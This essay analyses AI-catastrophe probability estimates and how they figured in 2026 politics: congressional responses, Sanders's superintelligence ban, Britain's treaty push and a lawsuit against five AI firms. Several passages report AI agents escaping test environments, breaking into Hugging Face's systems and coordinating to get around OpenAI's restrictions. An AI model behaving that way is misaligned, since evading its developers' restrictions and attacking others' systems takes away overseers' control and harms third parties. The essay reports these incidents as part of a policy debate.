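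Both sides have serious arguments, but neither has come close to testing them. If a reader sees even a few chances in 100 that humanity survives for the reason each reply gives, the book's argument can support a probability of catastrophe of 80% or 90%. A figure of 99.5% also requires confidence that every reply is wrong and that companies will go ahead.

### Restating the 99.999999%

To make Yampolskiy's post usable, a reader needs to define the event more precisely, for example as "AI kills most people or takes permanent control of humanity". The deadline can be 2124, a century after the interview with Fridman, and the condition is that someone builds general superintelligence.

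The next step is to allow for the argument being wrong. It is sound only if nobody can keep such a system under control, control fails by 2124, and that failure leads to the event. Someone who finds Yampolskiy very persuasive might give the first claim a probability of 95%, and each of the others 95% if the earlier ones are true. The argument would then be about 86% likely to be sound.

The reader also needs a probability of the event in case the argument is wrong. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked at comparisons such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations, and got starting estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2070 of anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The event here is wider and the deadline later, so 25% is a reasonable, fairly pessimistic choice:

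$$0.857 \times 1 + 0.143 \times 0.25 \approx 0.89$$

The choice of 25% matters less than it seems to. With 1 in 10,000 the answer would be 86%.

The same reader can also answer two other questions that people often confuse with this one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence in time, and a 1% chance of the event if nobody does. Suppose also that a quarter of these disasters end in extinction, which is roughly what one AI safety researcher has guessed for an AI takeover.

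| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's post | 99.999999% |
| Death of most people or permanent AI control by 2124, if someone builds superintelligence | 89% |
| The same event, whether or not anyone builds it | 80% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2124, whether or not anyone builds it | 20% |

The inputs are only illustrations, and Yampolskiy would reject most of them. But someone who largely agrees with him could hold them, and they still produce a probability of extinction no higher than the top of Hinton's range. That person could write: "If anyone builds general superintelligence, I think there is about a 90% chance that by 2124 AI will have killed most people or taken permanent control, and about 1 chance in 10 that it won't have. My estimate rests on an argument that nobody can control such a system indefinitely, not on a measured rate. If that argument turned out to be wrong,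 I'd say 25%."

### Restating an estimate near zero

PauseAI records LeCun's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe as "less likely than an asteroid", which lists often give as "below 0.01%". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million, 100 times lower than 0.01%. "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" sets a weaker upper bound than either, since someone who gives nuclear war a 5% chance could say it about a 0.5% risk.

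Take the event as human extinction from AI by 2124, with no condition, and the probability as 0.01%. LeCun has argued that people will design AI to stay under control, and won't build systems they can't make safe. Suppose that argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and that the risk would be 5% if it isn't:

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 \approx 0.005$$

The result is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. It would still be about 0.5% if LeCun meant one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

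Other optimists have given much lower estimates. The investor Marc Andreessen has said 0%, which breaks Cromwell's rule. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into a corner and suffocating him. A room holds more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, so the chance that they are all in even one half of it has more than 10²⁵ zeros after the decimal point. Taken literally, Booch's estimate is far closer to certainty than Yampolskiy's. With the same allowance for a wrong argument, Andreessen's and Booch's estimates also become about 0.5%. A reader who shares their view could write: "I think there is about 1 chance in 200 that AI causes human extinction by 2124, nearly all of it because I may be wrong that people will keep control."

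## What the AI estimates did in politics, and whether policy should rest on them

The probabilities of catastrophe quoted in politics from 2023 to 2026 were mostly between 10% and 25%, far below Yampolskiy's or Yudkowsky's estimates. It's hard to tell how much even these figures affected politics, because people quoted them most during months that also had hacking incidents, lawsuits and election campaigning.

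### Optimism at 15%

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The statement included no probability or deadline, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 99%.

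In the same year Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) as 15% and called that optimistic. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, this bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their p(doom) were about a thousandth of Khan's, or roughly 1 in 7,000. If "doom" means that everyone dies, a 15% chance of it amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths, though Khan may have been thinking of the 85% chance that things go well.

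### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He didn't say how likely this was, and "could" is true of a one-in-a-million risk as well as a 99% one.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". According to a Sky News report carried by the radio station Gaydio, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence, which he thought could come from AI systems building smarter versions of themselves.

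Readers soon mixed up the two posts. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticizes Hubinger's figure as "a hunch with a percent sign", but also gives its deadline as 2030, which was Coxon's. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If the yearly risk is constant, moving the deadline for a 10% chance from 2036 to the end of 2030 raises that risk from about 1% to about 2.4%.

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Forlini put the count above 150 million on 10 September, though one person can account for several views. Forlini quotes journalists who complained that Coxon hadn't revealed any secrets about either company or pointed to specific wrongdoing. The public had learned what some insiders believed but very little about their reasons.

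#### An alarm or an admission of ignorance

Inside an AI company, according to Axios, a "10% chance of catastrophe" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but most other people hear a safety warning. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

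The uncertainty doesn't make the figure less alarming, because a 10% credence based on little evidence is still a 10% credence. 10% was the wrong number to publish if Hubinger's real credence was 1%.

The Boeing comparison is still misleading in one way, because an airline can ground a plane by itself, but an AI company that stops can't be sure that its rivals will stop too.

### The response in Congress

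Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan AI committee. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require developers to build in a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system.

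People with more power were less alarmed. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centres but gave no sign of a wider effort to regulate AI. The House had only four working days left before the election. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials also dismissed the warnings.

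The warnings made at least one Democrat more sceptical. The senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon had said only that AI could kill everyone by 2030, so a figure of 99% would probably have persuaded this lawmaker even less. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save other committees from having to learn about the subject.

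Several of the measures discussed that week predated the warnings. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a fuller copy of the Reuters report, describes a House bill from July that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were already writing a bill on AI's "catastrophic risks". California enacted rules for independent AI auditors on 9 September, one day after Coxon's post, so the state's legislators must have passed the bill before the post appeared.

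Many proposals and promises followed the September warnings. Many Democrats said that month that they would take up AI in 2027, and their party won control of Congress in November. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Congress had still not regulated AI as of 12 November.

### Sanders's proposed ban

The most drastic proposal also began before Coxon's post. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to pause development. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

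Sanders and Casar give their reasons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. It describes AI systems that hacked into other companies, and more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also mentions viruses that researchers created with AI. It doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

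The bill doesn't need a probability estimate, because it sets limits on what AI systems can do. A legislator could support the ban whether they put the risk at 5% or 95%. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The first part of this definition is broad enough to include a system that only matched people at many tasks, though most writers reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses them.

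Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would require companies to get federal approval before releasing advanced systems, and people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, praised the two lawmakers but said "a more measured approach" was necessary, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

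Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the bill and was speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path. Cappelletti quotes him in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Scholz's view is close to the pessimists', but "most likely" suggests a probability above 50%, which is still far from 99%, and his forecast was conditional on the current path continuing.

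### A request for a treaty in Britain

The influence of Hubinger's post is easier to trace in Britain. On 9 September Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He cited Hubinger's comments and called for a multinational treaty on AI. He also asked Burnham to put AI on the agendas of the G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies.

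Burnham later did something similar, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek international agreement on AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". The G20 would negotiate it in 2027, and it would commit countries to keeping people in control of AI, reporting incidents and letting independent experts check developers' work.

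Jones's letter may not have caused the plan, even though he asked first. The government's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), doesn't mention Jones, Hubinger or any probability. It cites a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack's speed and nature suggested to Burnham that the attackers had used AI tools.

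Burnham read part of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee. The Institute said companies were using AI to build their next models, and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A minister can ask the Institute to support such claims with its test results, but Hubinger couldn't support "above 10%" that way.

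Britain also did less than some campaigners wanted. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government answered that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). As of 22 September Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). By early December Jones had a promise of G20 talks but no treaty.

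### The lawsuit against five companies

On 12 November four non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to stop them from developing more advanced models. The case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which means harm to a community's health or comfort. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint cites company leaders' warnings and recent incidents in which AI systems escaped test environments.

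One of the warnings is Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint also quotes Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Taken literally, "probably most likely" means a probability above 50%, though Altman immediately added that there would be great companies in the meantime.

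Amodei's 25% estimate can matter in court even though it is poor evidence of the true risk, because it is good evidence that the head of Anthropic considered the risk serious while the company kept building its models. The non-profits still have to show that building the models is unlawful. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November, and the companies had not filed a response.

The Alliance for Secure AI was one of the four non-profits, though in September it had wanted something more measured than Sanders's ban. Amodei's estimate was already a year old when the group changed its approach.

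Other court cases rely less on forecasts. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, and in September asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. That pause is the largest change in a company's behaviour recorded here. But OpenAI had already slowed the release of its Astra model in August, so Florida's request and Hubinger's figure may not have been the main reasons for the pause.

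### Other reasons for alarm

Hinton had been saying 10–20% for years, and Amodei had said 25% a year earlier, but neither estimate had caused a comparable reaction in Congress. The size of Hubinger's number therefore can't explain what happened in September, and something else must have made people readier to listen.

The most likely explanation is the series of security incidents. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini thinks this gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong when many were already worried about jobs and data centres' electricity use. The warning also came from someone who was still head of safety research at a leading AI company, which seemed to have good reason to want him to keep quiet.

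Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reports that some observers saw Hubinger's post as marketing, reasoning that a product that could end the world must be powerful. Others thought the post was a blunder. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, so a financial motive is unlikely for him. The coming sale also made the story more newsworthy.

Opinion polls can't separate these causes unless pollsters asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. A general rise in worry isn't enough, because opinion was turning against AI for other reasons too. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Cappelletti cites, found that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Hubinger's forecast has nothing to do with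 the environment.

### Did the near-certain estimates matter?

None of these actions can be traced to an estimate of 95% or more. Sanders's announcement and Burnham's statement contain no probabilities, Jones cited a figure above 10%, and the figure in the lawsuit is 25%.

The pessimists may still have had an indirect influence. Yudkowsky was calling for an end to large training runs in 2023, long before a senator proposed a ban on superintelligence. His arguments could have reached researchers and politicians who would never repeat his 99.5% estimate. Newspaper reports and press releases are unlikely to show this kind of influence, so its absence there doesn't rule it out.

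There is a stronger, though still modest, case that the 10% figure had a political effect. It helped turn a resignation into international news, and one politician cited it when asking for a treaty. Without it, Sanders would still have announced his ban, California would still have had its auditor law, and the Senate would still have been working on a bill.

### The case against using the numbers

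Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not let estimates of the probability of AI extinction influence policy. They wrote that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgment, and they think all three fail in this case.

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from past cases. They can compare the driver with others in the same city or of the same age, and the two estimates might differ by 20%. Political events are harder to compare. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, so a forecaster asked about a Greek exit had to look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control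 of it. The very wide range of starting estimates in Freitas-Groff's study supports their point.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as physics does for large asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

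That leaves judgment as a basis for the estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor found little special knowledge in the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Anyone could think of these possibilities, and nobody knows how to put a probability on them. A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of catastrophe are reliable either, because scores barely penalise forecasters who overestimate the chance of very rare events.

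#### What a government owes the public

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is political. Unlike someone betting on a horse, a government that restricts people's freedom has to give reasons that those people could accept. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download. Companies and researchers would lose something valuable, and "some experts said 10%" doesn't explain why they should.

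They also worry that experts turn a vague fear into a percentage, and that policymakers, most of whom aren't trained to handle very small or very large numbers, turn it back into a vague fear. Their example is Khan's optimistic 15%. They prefer the 2023 statement because it was at least openly a general warning, though they disagree with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and help "even if the risk is negligible". Better defences against cyberattacks would qualify, since criminals attack hospitals and power grids whether or not superintelligence arrives. Restrictions on AI development would not qualify, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, though they leave the argument for this to later work.

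### Replies in defence of forecasting

Forecasters answer that governments can't avoid relying on probabilities, even if they leave them unstated. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a reader can't tell whether it means 1% or one in a billion. When someone claims that restrictions would increase the danger, a reader can also ask by how much.

They add that governments plan for nuclear war even though it also has almost no precedent. Forecasts can also be useful because they change. Users of Metaculus put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still confidently writing that it wouldn't happen. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a single success, and the forecasters could follow troop movements from week to week. Forecasters of AI risk can follow events such as the 2026 hacking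 incidents, but nobody knows how much an escape from a test environment should raise the estimated chance of extinction.

Numbers can also show what two people really disagree about. Suppose Carla puts AI catastrophe at 10% and expects, with 80% probability, that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. Dev puts catastrophe at one in a million and the attack at 1%. If the attack happens, Carla has learned little and might move to 10.2%. Dev should be shaken, but can't consistently move above one in 10,000, because

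$$0.01 \times 0.0001 = 0.000001$$

already uses up all of Dev's original probability. So even a shocking event would leave them about a thousandfold apart. A government could still use the exchange, because it has learned that a blackout would be a surprise to one adviser and not to the other, and it can prepare for blackouts now.

#### Uncertainty in both directions

Probably the best objection comes from a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They accept that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but ask whether policies should also help if it is high.

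Some invented figures show what is at stake. Let *C* be the cost of a policy, *r* the share of the risk that it removes, and *L* the loss if everyone dies. On expected value alone, the policy is worth its cost if the risk is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{r \times L}$$

Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million makes *L* $80 quadrillion.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth the cost if the risk is above |
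|---|---|---|---|
| Safety audits | $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| Worldwide halt | $50 trillion | 90% | about 1 in 1,400 |

Both policies pass easily at a risk of 10% and still pass at 99.999999%, so the extra nines don't change either decision. At 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, the audits pass but the halt fails. The difference between 0.01% and 1% therefore determines whether to halt a whole industry.

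Narayanan and Kapoor can use this to argue that a government would be making an enormous decision based on a distinction that nobody knows how to draw. Their critic can use it to argue that a government that rejects the halt makes the same kind of judgment, because it assumes either that the risk is below about 1 in 1,400 or that a halt wouldn't work as claimed. If a halt would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no probability of catastrophe could justify it. The policy argument then depends more on the 90% in the table than on anyone's p(doom).

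Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That's reasonable for most laws, but it's less clearly right when a company's freedom to build something may put everyone else at risk without their consent. Audits and incident reports avoid much of this dispute. They cost relatively little, could catch ordinary security failures, and would produce some of the evidence that both sides lack.

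### Whether the numbers start the right conversation

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a discussion of AI risk. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and that only some of those reasons involve making better decisions.

Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still been useless, because they hadn't asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of AI catastrophe was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether the danger came from terrorists, a rogue system or a war, or which laws would reduce it.

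The events of September partly support Harford. The 10% estimate helped get the attention of people who had ignored the subject, and many of them argued for a few days about whether it was honest, cynical or mad. But when lawmakers had to put something in writing, they wrote about audits, kill switches, incident reports and limits on what AI systems may do, none of which required them to agree on a probability first.
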